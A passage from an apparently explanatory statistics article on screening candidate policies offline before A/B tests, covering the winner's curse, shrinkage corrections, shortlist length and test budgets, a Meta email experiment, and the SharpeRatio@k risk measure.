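A score of 2 puts a candidate in about the top 2%. With a correlation of 0.3, roughly one in four candidates with that score would still make the product worse. At 0.8, about one in 260 would. At 0.18, the correlation *AnyRank* reports for a learned robot simulator, 36% would. One of the logs in the discount experiment produced a correlation of −0.33, at which 76% of candidates scoring 2 would be worse than the current policy.

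The last column does not assume that the current policy is an average candidate. In a mature product, the current policy has usually survived years of competition. Spotify says its experiment results are skewed towards losses, because an improvement takes a great idea and flawless execution, while a single bug can make things worse. If only 10% of candidates beat the current policy, it is 1.28 standard deviations better than the average candidate, and the shortlist beats it on average only if r is above about 0.62. With a weaker screen, users in the candidate arms are worse off on average than users in the control arm, even if the screen does better than chance.

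The 200-candidate example assumed a strong screen. Under this model, a screen needs a correlation of about 0.78 to pass 70% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. With a correlation of 0.3, a shortlist of the same length would contain about six good candidates instead of 14. If the A/B test kept the same pass rates, about 11% of deployments would then be bad instead of 4%.

### The winner's curse at each stage

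Candidates chosen for their high estimates tend to have been overestimated, an effect called the *winner's curse*. Every estimate includes some random error, and choosing the highest estimates favours candidates whose error was upward.

Offline screening can greatly overstate the value of the candidates it selects. Suppose an offline score is the true value plus noise. If the correlation between scores and true values is 0.3, the noise has about ten times the variance of the true values. The top 5% of candidates by score then have an average score of 6.9 and an average true value of 0.62, measured in standard deviations of the true values, so the screen overstates their value elevenfold. With a correlation of 0.8, the averages are 2.6 and 1.65.

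The A/B test measures each rule again on new users, so luck in the old log does not affect the new results. But choosing a winner from the test creates a second winner's curse. If the shop had tested five equally good rules on 20,000 visitors each, the best result would on average overstate its rule's value by about 0.16 kept purchases per 100 visitors, which is as large as many of the real differences between the shop's rules.

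The overstatement is greatest when the wrong candidate wins. Xu, Qian and Gao (2025), in *MUSE*, derive the expected bias for two treatments, given which one came out ahead. If treatment 1 wins, its measured effect is too high on average by

(σ₁² / (n₁√V)) × φ(Δ/√V) / Φ(−Δ/√V),

where σ₁² is the variance of its outcomes, n₁ is its number of users, Δ is how much better treatment 2 really is, V is the variance of the measured difference, and φ is the height of the bell curve. Suppose the two arms are equally noisy and the true gap is one standard error of their difference. The better treatment wins 84% of the time, with a result that is too high by about 0.2 of an arm's own standard error. In the other 16% of tests the worse treatment wins, and its result is too high by about 1.1, five times as much. A false winner therefore tends to come with an especially misleading forecast.

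Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, point out that people use "winner's curse" for two different errors. The *selective* winner's curse is the winner's measured value minus the winner's true value. The *global* winner's curse is the winner's measured value minus the true value of the best treatment. They relate both to *regret*, the true value lost by failing to deploy the best treatment:

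selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret.

The shop deployed rule 120, which scored 4.25 in its test but had a true value of 3.95. The best rule in the test, rule 41, had a true value of 4.20. Rule 120's score was therefore 0.30 above its own true value (the selective curse) but only 0.05 above the true value of rule 41 (the global curse). The regret, the difference between the two true values, was 0.25.

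The identity covers only the treatments in the comparison. If the comparison includes rule 17, the missed winner with a true value of 4.40, regret rises from 0.25 to 0.45, the global curse becomes −0.15, and the selective curse remains 0.30. Better analysis of the A/B test could reduce the selective curse, and a luckier or larger test could have removed the original 0.25 of regret, but the additional 0.20 comes entirely from the screen.

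Small tests make the winner's curse much worse, because only a large overestimate can reach significance. If the true gain is one standard error, any significant win must overstate it by a factor of at least 1.96. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which 3 of 82 visitors responded to the old page and 12 of 75 to the new one, a reported gain of 337% with a p-value of 0.009. They have worked on tens of thousands of A/B tests and have never seen a gain in conversions near that size. Detecting a 10% gain with 80% power would have taken 41,642 visitors per arm. The actual test had about 3% power to detect such a gain, so even at Microsoft's success rate of 33%, 63% of significant results would be false positives.

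In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) retested four popular web-design ideas, such as rounded buttons and a purchase button that stays on screen, in eight experiments with a median of 2.4 million users. All eight estimated effects were substantially smaller than those in earlier reports. Two were significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction. The ideas may have worked better on the websites where they were originally tested, but Kohavi and colleagues think low power is the more likely explanation for many of the earlier claims. A team that picks its candidates from published success stories is therefore using a screen with a severe winner's curse.

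### How much to discount a winning result

A standard correction combines the test result with what the organisation knew about such candidates beforehand. Suppose the candidates' true gains θ follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ. This is the *prior*. The test measures x, which is θ plus an error with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true gain θ given the result x is proportional to

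exp(−(x − θ)² / 2σ²) × exp(−(θ − m)² / 2τ²).

The left factor is large when θ is close to the measured result, and the right factor is large when gains of size θ are common. Their product is another bell curve, so its mean lies at its peak. At the peak, the derivative of the exponent is zero:

(x − θ) / σ² = (θ − m) / τ².

Solving for θ gives the expected true gain:

wx + (1 − w)m, with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

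This is called *shrinkage* because it pulls the result towards the prior mean. If the prior mean is 0 and the prior spread and test error are both 1%, w is one half, and a measured gain of 2% implies an expected gain of 1%. That result is just significant, but there is still about an 8% chance that the candidate is worse than the control. Under the same assumptions, significant wins would have an average measured gain of 2.6% and a true gain of 1.3%.

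The prior is hard to know. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a paper from Meta, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) set m to zero and estimate τ from earlier experiments, roughly by taking the spread of past results and subtracting the part that test error would produce. A few changes have far larger effects than a bell curve would predict, and ordinary shrinkage discounts them too heavily, so their *hybrid shrinkage* gives each experiment its own prior variance, (x² + τ²)/4, in place of τ². If τ and σ are both 1%, a measured gain of 1% becomes 0.33% instead of the 0.5% it would be under ordinary shrinkage, a gain of 2% becomes 1.1% instead of 1%, and a gain of 10% becomes 9.6% instead of 5%.

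Mudd and colleagues tested this on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on later, separate samples. The uncorrected results differed from the repeats by 0.128 percentage points on average. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the difference to 0.112, and hybrid shrinkage reduced it to 0.101, which is 21% lower than with no correction. The repeats also contain chance error, so even a perfect estimate of the true effect would have differed from them. In simulations where large effects were common, ordinary shrinkage could do worse than no correction, but hybrid shrinkage always did better.

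A gain of ten standard errors is too large to be luck, but it may be caused by a bug in the test, which no shrinkage formula can correct. Trusting very large results therefore makes sense only if chance is the only source of error. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer cite Twyman's law, that any figure which looks interesting or different is usually wrong.

A better forecast does not necessarily lead to a better choice. If the arms are the same size and share one prior, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so the shop would still have picked rule 120 but expected less from it. Some corrections make the choice worse. *Sample splitting*, which means picking the winner on one half of the users and measuring it on the other half, removes the selective curse. But if the true gap between two arms equals one standard error, choosing on half the data raises the expected regret from 16% to 24% of the gap.

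Berman and colleagues compared nine corrections in simulations and found that none was best for every purpose. One set of simulations imitated the testing platform Optimizely, with 2 to 10 arms, 82% of which had no effect. Deploying the arm with the highest result gave the lowest regret for every number of arms. With few arms, *cross-fitting*, which swaps the two halves of a split sample and averages the results, gave the least biased forecasts of the winner's value, while shrinkage gave the smallest squared error. As the number of arms grew, resampling methods had a smaller squared error than shrinkage.

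### How screening changes the prior

If the prior is right, a shrunk estimate needs no further adjustment just because winners were chosen by their test results. Mudd and colleagues prove this for a collection of different product changes. Once the analyst knows the test result x, learning that x was high enough to launch adds no information about the true effect θ. An offline score, however, contains information about θ that is not in x.

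In the continuous model, the prior for a candidate's true gain has mean 0 and spread τ before screening. If the candidate's offline score is s, the prior after screening has mean rsτ and spread τ√(1 − r²). The table shows the expected true gain when the measured gain is 2% and the test error and τ are both 1%.

| Candidate | Expected gain if half of all candidates beat the current policy | Expected gain if 10% do |
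|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Scored 2 offline, r = 0.3 | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Scored 2 offline, r = 0.8 | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The same A/B result can therefore imply an expected gain of anywhere from 0.4% to 1.7%. Analysts discount the winner's measured gain too much if they ignore a good screen, and too little if they assume that the average candidate is as good as the current policy when most are worse.

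Basing each candidate's prior on its offline score can also change which candidate should win. Suppose half of all candidates beat the current policy and r is 0.8. A candidate that scored 2 offline and gained 1.8% in the test has an expected gain of about 1.7%, while one that scored 1 offline and gained 2.0% in the test has an expected gain of 1.1%.

Estimating the prior from past A/B tests avoids part of the problem, since those candidates had also passed a screen. This works only while the screen and the supply of candidates stay much the same. Suppose a team estimated its prior from shortlists of the top 5% of candidates, with a correlation of 0.8. It then starts using AI agents that tune candidates to the offline score, and the correlation falls to 0.3. With the old prior, the team would expect a true gain of 1.8% from a measured gain of 2%, when it should expect about 1.3%. Its forecasts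 would become too optimistic just as its screen got worse, and each A/B result would look normal on its own.

When screening works well, fixing the prior mean at zero causes the opposite error, discounting the winners too much. In simulations by Mudd and colleagues, ordinary shrinkage grew less accurate as the true average effect rose above zero. They also simulated *hidden selection*, in which a company launches changes that do well on two metrics, such as clicks and revenue, but analyses only one of them. Ordinary shrinkage over-discounted the winners more when the effects on the two metrics were more closely correlated. Hybrid shrinkage had less bias but a larger squared error. An offline screen selects in a similar way, because it admits candidates based on a quantity that the A/B test analysis usually leaves out.

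## How does the size of the online test budget change the risk?

An organisation can use a larger online test budget to test more candidates or to test each candidate on more users. Testing more candidates reduces the number of missed winners, but it also makes users more likely to encounter a bad policy and makes a false winner more likely to arise by chance. Testing each candidate on more users makes false winners rarer, but it exposes more people to each bad candidate before the test ends and doesn't recover any winners the screen removed.

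### Testing more candidates

If the shop tests ten rules instead of five, with 20,000 visitors for each, it cannot miss more winners than before, because the top ten rules include the top five. The gain depends on the screen. If a screen ranked the 200 rules at random, the best rule would have a 2.5% chance of making a shortlist of five and a 5% chance of making a shortlist of ten. With the shop's screen, even a shortlist of 100 would have left out rule 17.

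The risk to users grows faster. Call a policy unsafe if the organisation would never knowingly show it to anyone. If each shortlisted policy is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a shortlist of k policies contains at least one unsafe policy is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 5%, this is 23% for five policies and 40% for ten.

Real candidates are seldom independent. Ten versions of a chatbot that share a base model may also share its flaws. In the extreme case, either all ten are unsafe or none is. The chance of exposing anyone to an unsafe version then stays at 5% however many are tested, but if it happens, every candidate arm is unsafe. The expected number of unsafe policies on a shortlist of k is 0.05k whether the candidates are independent or perfectly correlated.

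Testing more candidates also lowers their average quality if the screen is good, because a good screen ranks the best candidates first. Suppose, in the continuous model from the previous section, that offline scores have a correlation of 0.8 with true values and the current policy beats 90% of candidates. The top 5 of 200 candidates are then on average about 0.6 standard deviations better than the current policy, the top 20 are about 0.1 better, and the top 50 are about 0.3 worse. Users in the candidate arms would therefore gain on average from a test of the top 5 or 20 and lose from a test of the top 50. With a useless screen, the average quality is equally poor however many candidates are tested.

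False winners become more likely too. If every arm is useless and each has a 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975ᵏ for k arms, or about 5% for two and 22% for ten. These figures are slightly too high for an ordinary A/B test because they assume each arm has its own control group. Wason and Robertson (2020), in *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials*, simulated drug trials with a shared control, in which each drug had a 5% chance of working. With no correction for multiple comparisons, at least one useless drug passed in 6.0% of trials with three drugs, 8.9% with five and 14.0% with ten. With separate control groups, the figure for ten drugs would have been about 21%.

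A shared control lowers this chance because errors in the comparisons tend to occur together. But *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group* (Molloy, White and colleagues, 2022) points out that once one false positive has occurred, others are more likely. In the shop's test, for example, the control group scored 3.85 by bad luck when the current policy's true value was 4.00, which made all five rules look 0.15 better than they should have.

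As in the odds chain, adding arms of the same quality doesn't change the share of winners that are false. In Wason and Robertson's setting, where a drug that works passes 90% of the time, about a third of the drugs that pass don't work, whether a trial has three arms or ten. A company that ships everything that passes should watch that share. The chance of at least one false winner matters more when a single mistaken launch would be serious.

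The standard remedy is a stricter threshold for each arm, but this discards more good candidates. In Wason and Robertson's ten-drug trials, a strict correction raised the share of recommended drugs that worked from 75% to 94% when few drugs worked. When half the drugs worked, the correction could raise that share only slightly, and it lowered the share of rejected drugs that were useless from 92% to 82%. Medical researchers disagree about whether to correct at all. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* (Wason, Stecher and Mander, 2014) found that 49% of 59 multi-arm trials in four leading journals had corrected for multiple testing.

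### Dividing the same users among more candidates

So far each new candidate has brought its own users. When traffic is fixed, each new candidate takes users from the others, and the test becomes less able to tell them apart. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives the standard formula for the number of users each arm needs:

n = 2σ²(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome between users and δ is the smallest change that the test should reliably detect. For the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. If U users are split equally among k candidates and a control, then n = U / (k + 1), and solving for δ gives

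δ = 2.80σ √(2(k + 1) / U).

If a site has 1.1 million users available for the test and a conversion rate of 5%, then σ² = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. With ten candidates and a control, each arm gets 100,000 users, and the smallest reliably detectable change is about 0.27 percentage points. With two candidates and a control, each arm gets about 367,000 users, and the smallest reliably detectable change falls to about 0.14 points. A candidate with a true gain of 0.14 points would pass the two-candidate test 80% of the time but the ten-candidate test only 31% of the time.

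Users can also be split unequally among experiments. *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation* (2026) derives a way to divide users among a known set of experiments while guaranteeing each one a stated power, but the total number of users stays fixed.

The total test-time harm is

H = Σ nᵢ max(0, J₀ − Jᵢ),

where J₀ is the value of the current policy, and Jᵢ and nᵢ are the value of candidate i and its number of users. In the shop's test, rule 88 cost 200 kept purchases and rule 120 cost 10, so H was 210. (Candidates better than the control count as zero here, because their users' gains do not compensate anyone else.)

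With an equal split, total harm is H = U × k / (k + 1) × d, where d is the average shortfall of the candidates, again counting the good ones as zero. Going from two candidates to ten raises k / (k + 1) only from 0.67 to 0.91, so total harm rises by about a third if the extra candidates are no worse than the first two. With a fixed number of users per arm, it would rise fivefold.

The table shows what happens to the 1.1 million users when each candidate has an independent 5% chance of being unsafe.

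| Candidates | Users per arm | Smallest detectable change (points) | Chance that at least one is unsafe | Expected users given an unsafe policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 367,000 | 0.14 | 10% | 37,000 |
| 5 | 183,000 | 0.20 | 23% | 46,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.27 | 40% | 50,000 |
| 20 | 52,000 | 0.38 | 64% | 52,000 |
| 50 | 22,000 | 0.59 | 92% | 54,000 |

How much riskier a long shortlist is depends on how the organisation counts harm. The chance of an incident rises from 10% to 92% down the table, while the expected number of people affected rises by less than half. If the harm is a slightly worse search page, the number of people affected matters more, and a long list is only slightly riskier than a short one. But a long list is much riskier if showing an unsafe policy to 20,000 people is already a disaster, because the chance of an incident then matters more.

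### How many candidates to test

The best number of candidates to test depends on whether the organisation can deploy several winners or only one. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, using data from past Netflix tests. They assumed that each idea's true effect is drawn from a bell curve estimated from earlier experiments, and looked for the number of tests that would maximise the total gain from a pool of 250 million users.

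When every good idea can ship, the best plan is to run many small tests. Netflix's tests typically used several million users each. If running a test cost nothing, the calculated optimum was several orders of magnitude more tests than Netflix ran, each far smaller. Even with a substantial fixed cost per test, the optimum was at least several times the number Netflix ran. Small tests lead to many mistakes, but mostly about ideas with tiny effects, and the gains from finding more good ideas outweigh the losses from those mistakes.

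When only one candidate can ship, the best number is much smaller. Testing too few misses good ideas, while testing too many makes the results so noisy that the winner's curse takes over. The same thing happens with the 1.1 million users above. If the candidates' true effects average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the candidate with the highest measured result is truly better than the current policy by this much on average:

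| Candidates tested | Average true gain of the top scorer (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.104 |
| 10 | 0.127 |
| 20 | 0.135 |
| 50 | 0.126 |
| 100 | 0.108 |

The peak is at about 20 candidates, but it is very flat, and going from 10 to 20 adds less than 0.01 points. The peak would come earlier if the candidates further down the list were weaker. Sudijono and colleagues acknowledge that average quality may fall as an organisation tests more ideas, but their model doesn't include this.

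Their calculation adds up only the effects of shipped changes, so it also leaves out harm during the test, such as when a user spends a month with a terrible policy that the company then drops. Both this omission and their assumption that gains and losses matter equally favour testing more. Under that assumption, the best threshold for shipping was a one-sided p-value closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. To justify the usual 0.05, the company would have to weigh a loss about 60 times as heavily as an equal gain. That weighting would be odd for a small change in a streaming service's metrics, but it could be reasonable for a policy that might injure someone.

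Experiments with simulated robots show the same limit. When Bozkurt and colleagues divided 160,000 steps of online interaction equally among 16 candidate policies, picking the best performer worked better than relying on offline estimates. They attribute this mainly to the budget, which was large enough to measure every policy reliably, and warn that an equal split could work poorly with many candidates and too little interaction.

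### Giving each candidate more users

With a purchase rate of 4% and 20,000 visitors per arm, the formula for the smallest detectable change gives a difference of about 0.55 kept purchases per 100 visitors. The shop's test therefore could not reliably detect rule 41's true advantage of 0.20 over the current policy. Rule 17's advantage of 0.40 would also have been too small to detect reliably if that rule had reached the test.

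Reliably detecting a gain of 0.20 would take about 151,000 visitors per arm. With five rules and a control, that is about 900,000 people, or nearly half of the shop's monthly traffic. The shop would then lose about 1,500 kept purchases to rule 88 during the test, instead of 200. But it would have a good chance of deploying rule 41, which would bring about 4,000 more kept purchases a month than the current policy, instead of rule 120, which loses about 1,000. Rule 41's gains would make up for the larger test's losses within a month of deployment, but the visitors assigned to rule 88 would get none of the benefit.

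Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, worked out the best size of test for this kind of trade-off. In their setting, a company tries two versions of something on n customers each, and then gives the better performer to everyone who is left. They estimated how much versions typically differ from 2,101 earlier website tests. If the true values have a standard deviation of τ, the chance of deploying the worse version is

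1/2 − (1/π) arctan(τ√n / σ).

For a page that 100,000 people will visit in total, their formulas give the following losses, compared with showing everyone the better version from the start.

| Visitors per version in the test | Chance of deploying the worse version | Clicks lost during the test | Clicks lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 50% | 0 | 1,693 |
| 2,284 | 10.0% | 77 | 79 |
| 18,468 | 3.6% | 625 | 7 |

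The largest test is the size a standard power calculation recommends for detecting a 2% relative gain. It makes about a third as many wrong deployments as the small test but loses four times as many clicks (0.91% of the possible total against 0.22%), because more than 18,000 people see the worse page during the test. The small test's extra mistakes lose few clicks because they happen mostly when the two versions are almost equally good.

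This does not mean that companies should generally run tiny tests. The best size is slightly below (σ / 2τ)√N, where N is everyone the decision will affect, including the people in the test. A hundred times as many visitors would justify a test about ten times as large. A website that keeps its winning page for two years should count two years of visitors, even if the test lasts only two weeks. Feit and Berman also find that a test that is too large loses less than one that is too small by the same number of users, so a team that is unsure should choose a larger test.

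The model gives equal weight to clicks lost during the test and clicks lost afterwards, and its bell curve assigns a very low probability to disasters. It also assumes that the two versions are equally likely to be better before the test begins. If one version might be unsafe, the company would have reason both to stop the test early and to require strong evidence before deployment, and no single number of test users would meet both needs.

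### Expected online performance

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov drew attention to the size of the budget in *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains policies on logged data alone. Researchers often trained many versions of a policy, tried them all in the target environment and reported the best. A practitioner who can try only two or three might get a much worse result.

At a conference in 2022, the two proposed a measure called *expected online performance*, the average value of the best policy found if b randomly chosen policies go online:

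EOP(b) = E[max(V₁, …, V_b)] = ∫ v dF(v)ᵇ.

Here V₁ to V_b are the values of the chosen policies, and F(v) is the share of all available policies worth v or less. (The summed version printed in the paper has an extra factor of 1/N, which does not follow from the integral.)

For five policies worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, testing one at random gives an average value of 3. With two random picks, the chance that neither is worth more than v is (v/5)², which makes the average best value 3.8. With three picks it is 4.2, so the second test adds 0.8 and the third adds 0.4. These figures assume the same policy can come up more than once. Without repeats, the averages for two and three picks would be 4 and 4.5.

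Kurenkov and Kolesnikov then recalculated published results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to imitate the actions in the log. *Conservative Q-learning*, or CQL, estimates the value of actions and lowers its estimates for those that rarely appear in the log.

| Policies tested online | Behavioural cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,794 | 1,773 |
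| 2 | 2,057 | 1,954 |
| 3 | 2,179 | 2,072 |
| 4 | – | 2,161 |
| 8 | – | 2,391 |
| 15 | – | 2,603 |
| 30 | – | 2,832 |

CQL's best policy scored 2,832, against 2,179 for behavioural cloning, but with a budget of up to four online tests, a team would do better with behavioural cloning, which had only three versions to try. The figures for each budget come from picking policies without repeats, since at the full budget they equal the best policy's score. Two other methods, CRR and BREMEN, also swapped ranks between budgets of four and eight.

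This comparison is slightly unfair because it sets 3 versions against 30. But Kurenkov and Kolesnikov tuned every method equally in simulations of energy management, stock trading and industrial control, and behavioural cloning was again competitive at small budgets. They also found that the best offline screen depended on the budget. With few online tests, picking policies at random was sometimes as good as any screen they tried.

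The measure ignores harm, because it takes the maximum and forgets every policy that was not the best. Return to the five policies worth 1 to 5, and let the current policy be worth 3. Going from one random pick to three raises expected online performance from 3 to 4.2. It also raises the chance of giving users a policy worse than the current one from 40% to 78%. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge that this limits the measure's use in risky settings such as healthcare and driving. (Kiyohara and colleagues later proposed SharpeRatio@k, which weighs the gain against the risk, and advise testing at least four policies.)

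The measure also assumes that an online test reveals each policy's exact value. Trying another policy can then never make the final choice worse, but it can when the values are noisy, as Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They counted the budget in single runs, each of which gives one noisy result. In each simulated test, they drew 8 of 20 trained policies, used an algorithm to choose which one to run next, and recorded the true value of the policy that looked best so far.

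Performance usually improved with more runs, but on some tasks it dipped first. On one Hopper dataset, a group of policies had mediocre averages but occasionally produced a better run than the consistently good policies. Jackson and colleagues call these *distractor policies*. The algorithm began by trying every policy once, and the more policies it had tried, the more likely it was to pick a distractor because of one lucky run. Only repeated runs could correct this. A company that adds arms to an A/B test without adding users takes a similar risk.

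### Fifty emails at Meta

An experiment at Meta shows how much the length of a shortlist can matter when the screen is poor. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, tested 50 versions of a promotional email, which advertisers call *creatives*, on 5.1 million recipients. People wrote 10 of them and a language model wrote the other 40.

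The screen was a second, small language model that the team had trained on the advertiser's past A/B tests to predict which of two texts would do better. Starting from a human-written email, the first model wrote five alternatives and the screen ranked them. The first model then used the ranking to write five more, and the screen ranked all ten. The team repeated this many times, took the top version from each run, and had people review the results before launch. The emails went out in three batches. The first was split equally among the creatives, and the later ones gave more emails to the creatives that seemed most likely to be best.

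Six creatives from the AI process had higher open rates than the best human-written one, and the best of them had a 45.1% higher rate. The screen had ranked that creative 19th. The creative it ranked first finished 43rd of 50 by open rate, below the average human-written email. The table shows how many of the six would have been on shortlists of different lengths.

| Length of shortlist | Found by the screen | Average for a random shortlist |
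|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 5 | 3.6 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a screen only needs to include a winner in its shortlist, not identify it. They recommend judging the screen by its *recall*, the share of strong candidates it keeps. The top 30 did well on this measure, keeping five of the six strong candidates.

But the evidence that this screen ranked better than chance is weak. A random 30 of the 50 would include an average of 3.6 of the six, and at least five about 22% of the time. A random ten would include none about 24% of the time, so the screen's failure at the top could also be luck. A random list would also have produced about half of the improvement between 10 and 30 places. However, the screen had already dropped the AI texts it scored lowest, and telling the remaining ones apart is probably harder than ranking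 the full set.

The 45.1% lift is harder to dismiss, but some of it could come from testing 40 AI creatives against only 10 human ones. The best of 40 will usually beat the best of 10 even if the writers are equally good, and in that case the AI creatives would still take all six top places about 24% of the time. Two other campaigns had similar imbalances and results. The best AI version beat the best human one by 46.7% in a push notification with 10 AI and 3 human versions, and by 36.2% in another email with 25 and 7. None of the three tests included AI texts written without the screen's guidance, so we can't tell from them how much the screen contributed. The tests also measured engagement, such as opening an email, and Lee and colleagues do not report whether the winners led to more sales.

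Lee and colleagues ran simulations to separate the effect of the shortlist from the effect of how the traffic was divided. They set each creative's true open rate to the one seen in the experiment. One slate had 20 arms, made up of the screen's top 10 AI creatives and all 10 human-written creatives. The other had 40 arms, with the screen's top 30 AI creatives and the same 10 human-written ones. For each slate, one version of the test split the emails equally and another shifted them towards the leaders as results came in. The table gives the results for 100,000 emails, averaged over 1,000 runs. Losses are relative to the best creative, in units of the average open rate of the human-written creatives.

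| Slate | Division of emails | Chance that the final choice beats the best human creative | Average loss per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 AI + 10 human | Equal | 0% | 0.488 |
| Top 10 AI + 10 human | Adaptive | 0% | 0.483 |
| Top 30 AI + 10 human | Equal | 100% | 0.442 |
| Top 30 AI + 10 human | Adaptive | 100% | 0.156 |

The short slate contained no creative better than the best human one, so the test could not find one however many emails it sent. With the long slate, the test almost always found one after about 10,000 emails. Dividing the emails adaptively made hardly any difference to the final choice, but it cut the loss during the test by about two thirds on the long slate.

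The long slate also lost slightly less performance during the test when the emails were split equally, although it had twice as many arms. With a good screen, a longer slate loses more because the later choices are weaker than the first ones. At Meta, the screen's first ten choices were so poor that adding the next twenty raised the average.

A test with only 10,000 emails, or about 250 per creative with an equal split, succeeds because the differences between creatives are large. The simulations treat the observed open rates as exact, which exaggerates the gaps a little, but a lift of 45% is still easy to detect. The number of users needed grows with the inverse square of the effect. Wang and colleagues reported a YouTube change that raised its metric by 0.06%, about 1/750 of the 45% lift. Detecting it would take more than 500,000 times as many users for an equally noisy metric. Meta's email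 team could test 50 creatives because it had far more recipients than it needed to tell them apart. A team looking for gains of 0.06% has to take users away from every other arm each time it adds a candidate.

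## How can the risk of a shortlist be measured?

Lee and colleagues judge a screen by the share of strong candidates it keeps, but that share doesn't account for the weak candidates that also reach users. Researchers more often grade offline screens on accuracy, but none of the three standard accuracy measures shows how risky a shortlist is.

### What accuracy measures miss

*Mean squared error* is the average of (estimate − J)² over all candidates. Squaring removes the sign, so scoring a good policy 5 points too low counts the same as scoring a bad policy 5 points too high. The average also includes candidates ranked far below the shortlist.

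Even a small error can reorder candidates that are nearly tied, as with the ad rankers at Meta. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* includes a test on survival records of 11,400 pairs of twins. The typical error of importance sampling in that test was only 1.6% of the policy value, but this was 62% of the gap between the best and worst candidates.

*Rank correlation* compares the order of the offline scores with the order of the true values. For n candidates it is

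1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between candidate i's two ranks. Placing a good policy eight ranks too low costs as much as placing a bad policy eight ranks too high.

*Regret@k* is the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the best policy on a shortlist of k. It measures how much value is lost when the shortlist misses the best candidate. The shop's regret@5 is 4.40 − 4.20 = 0.20, and it would still be 0.20 if rule 88 had sold nothing. Of the policies on the shortlist, only the best affects regret@k, as with the expected online performance proposed by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov.

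Measures of selection can also disagree with each other. On slates of six or seven candidates, *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* reports that the direct method picked the best one 36% of the time and importance sampling 31%, yet the direct method had the higher average regret. It was right more often, but its mistakes cost more. (The benchmark has only five datasets, so these differences could be chance.)

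Kiyohara and colleagues constructed two estimators that have equal values on all three measures, and both have zero regret. Estimator X underrates good policies, while estimator Y shortlists poor ones.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Ten candidates have true values of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. Screen A scores every candidate correctly except the one worth 9, which it scores at 0.5. Screen B scores every candidate correctly except the one worth 1, which it scores at 9.5.

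| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Rank correlation | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Regret@3 | 0 | 0 |
| True values of the top three | 10, 8, 7 | 10, 1, 9 |

Each screen has one error of 8.5 points. Screen A's error replaces a very good policy with a good one, while screen B's error gives a third of the users in the candidate arms the worst policy available.

### SharpeRatio@k

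Kiyohara and colleagues proposed *SharpeRatio@k* to tell such screens apart. The idea comes from finance, where the Sharpe ratio divides an investment's gain by how much its price fluctuates. They treat the shortlist as a portfolio of policies and define

SharpeRatio@k = (best@k − J₀) / std@k.

Here best@k is the highest true value on the shortlist and J₀ is the value of the current policy, so the numerator is the most the organisation could gain from the test. The denominator, std@k, is the standard deviation of the true values on the shortlist:

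std@k = √((1/k) Σ (Jᵢ − mean@k)²),

where Jᵢ is the true value of policy i and mean@k is the average over the shortlist. Kiyohara and colleagues use it as a measure of the risk during the A/B test, because a shortlist that mixes good policies with terrible ones has a large spread.

If the current policy is worth 5 in the invented example, both screens have a numerator of 5. Screen A's shortlist has a standard deviation of 1.25 and screen B's has 4.03, so A scores 4.0 and B scores 1.2. Estimators X and Y also have the same numerator, but Y has a much larger spread and therefore a lower score.

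The analogy with finance is loose, because an investment's price fluctuates over time, whereas std@k measures the spread across different policies at one moment. A policy far better than the others increases that spread, just as a far worse one does.

The definition can also cause confusion because the standard deviation has been calculated in two ways. In slides from May 2024, Kiyohara and colleagues use a shortlist with true values of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.2 and a current policy worth 1.0. They report a standard deviation of 0.75 and a score of 1.33, which requires dividing by k − 1. The paper's formula divides by k, which gives 0.61 and 1.63. The choice does not affect the order of two screens with the same budget, but it matters when comparing budgets, because dividing by k raises the score by 41% at k = 2 and by only 5% at k = 10.

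Kiyohara and colleagues count the current policy as one of the candidates and conclude that the score is never negative. This is true only if the current policy is also on the shortlist. Without it, the numerator is negative when every shortlisted policy is worse than the current one. When the current policy is on the shortlist and nothing there improves on it, the score is zero, whether the other policies are slightly worse or disastrous.

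### Weak and strong current policies

The preferred estimator can depend on how good the current policy is. In a second constructed case, estimator W always underestimates and estimator Z scores candidates at random. Their accuracy measures differ little, according to *Risk-Return Assessments of OPE via SharpeRatio@k*, a documentation page for the team's open-source software, SCOPE-RL. W has a squared error of 60.1 and a rank correlation of 0.079, Z has a squared error of 58.6 and a rank correlation of 0.023, and both have a regret@1 of 9.0.

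SharpeRatio@k favours W when the current policy is worth 5, favours neither when it is worth 10, and favours Z when it is worth 15. Two invented shortlists of three reproduce the pattern:

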